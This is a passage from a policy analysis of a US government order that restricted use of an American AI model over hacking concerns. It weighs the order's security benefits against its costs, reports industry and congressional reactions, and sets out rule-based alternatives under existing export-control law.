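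That purpose can also serve security, if early testing finds dangerous weaknesses. But it turns a voluntary scheme into one backed by a threat, which Congress had not approved. Most likely, officials were genuinely worried about hacking, chose the fastest legal tool without checking how well it fitted the problem, and then found it useful as leverage. The evidence for a vendetta is much weaker and mostly concerns timing.

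### Costs and alternatives

The order stopped everyone from using the models, including American hospitals and banks, so applying Schelling's test means counting the defences that the United States and its allies lost. Axios reports that the loss held back allies' cyber capabilities. All users lost access to the models for two weeks, and most lost it until the end of June. In return, the order denied foreign spies one model for 18 days, starting three days after they could first have used it. That benefit outweighs the loss only if the safeguards were much better on 30 June than on 12 June, so it matters that nobody has said what changed.

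Graylin and Rosenwasser think the greater harm was to trust. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the next day, and that a Japanese developer advertised its model as free of "the risk of export controls". They see these releases as responses to the order. No company can train and test a model overnight, so the order can have affected only their timing and advertising. But the advertisement shows that sellers expected foreign buyers to worry about losing access. Once a customer moves to downloaded weights, no later American order about use can reach them.

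Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that perfect safeguards are probably impossible, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every developer. Members of Congress made similar complaints about the procedure. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised the growing use of private letters to single companies in place of rules that apply equally to all. Just Security suggested that the department could end speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat and on what a developer must do to remove it.

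Mayer Brown describes a way to do this under existing law. Once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could put models with those features in its temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know the limit, and a company could show that a rival's model exceeded it too. BIS could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers the control without revealing how anyone had bypassed a safeguard.

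Such a rule would still need a test for open models. If, a few months later, a Chinese developer publishes weights with the same hacking ability as the restricted American model, the restriction no longer keeps that ability from foreign intelligence services and only stops foreign customers from buying the American model. A rule meant purely for security would then lapse or apply only to more capable models.
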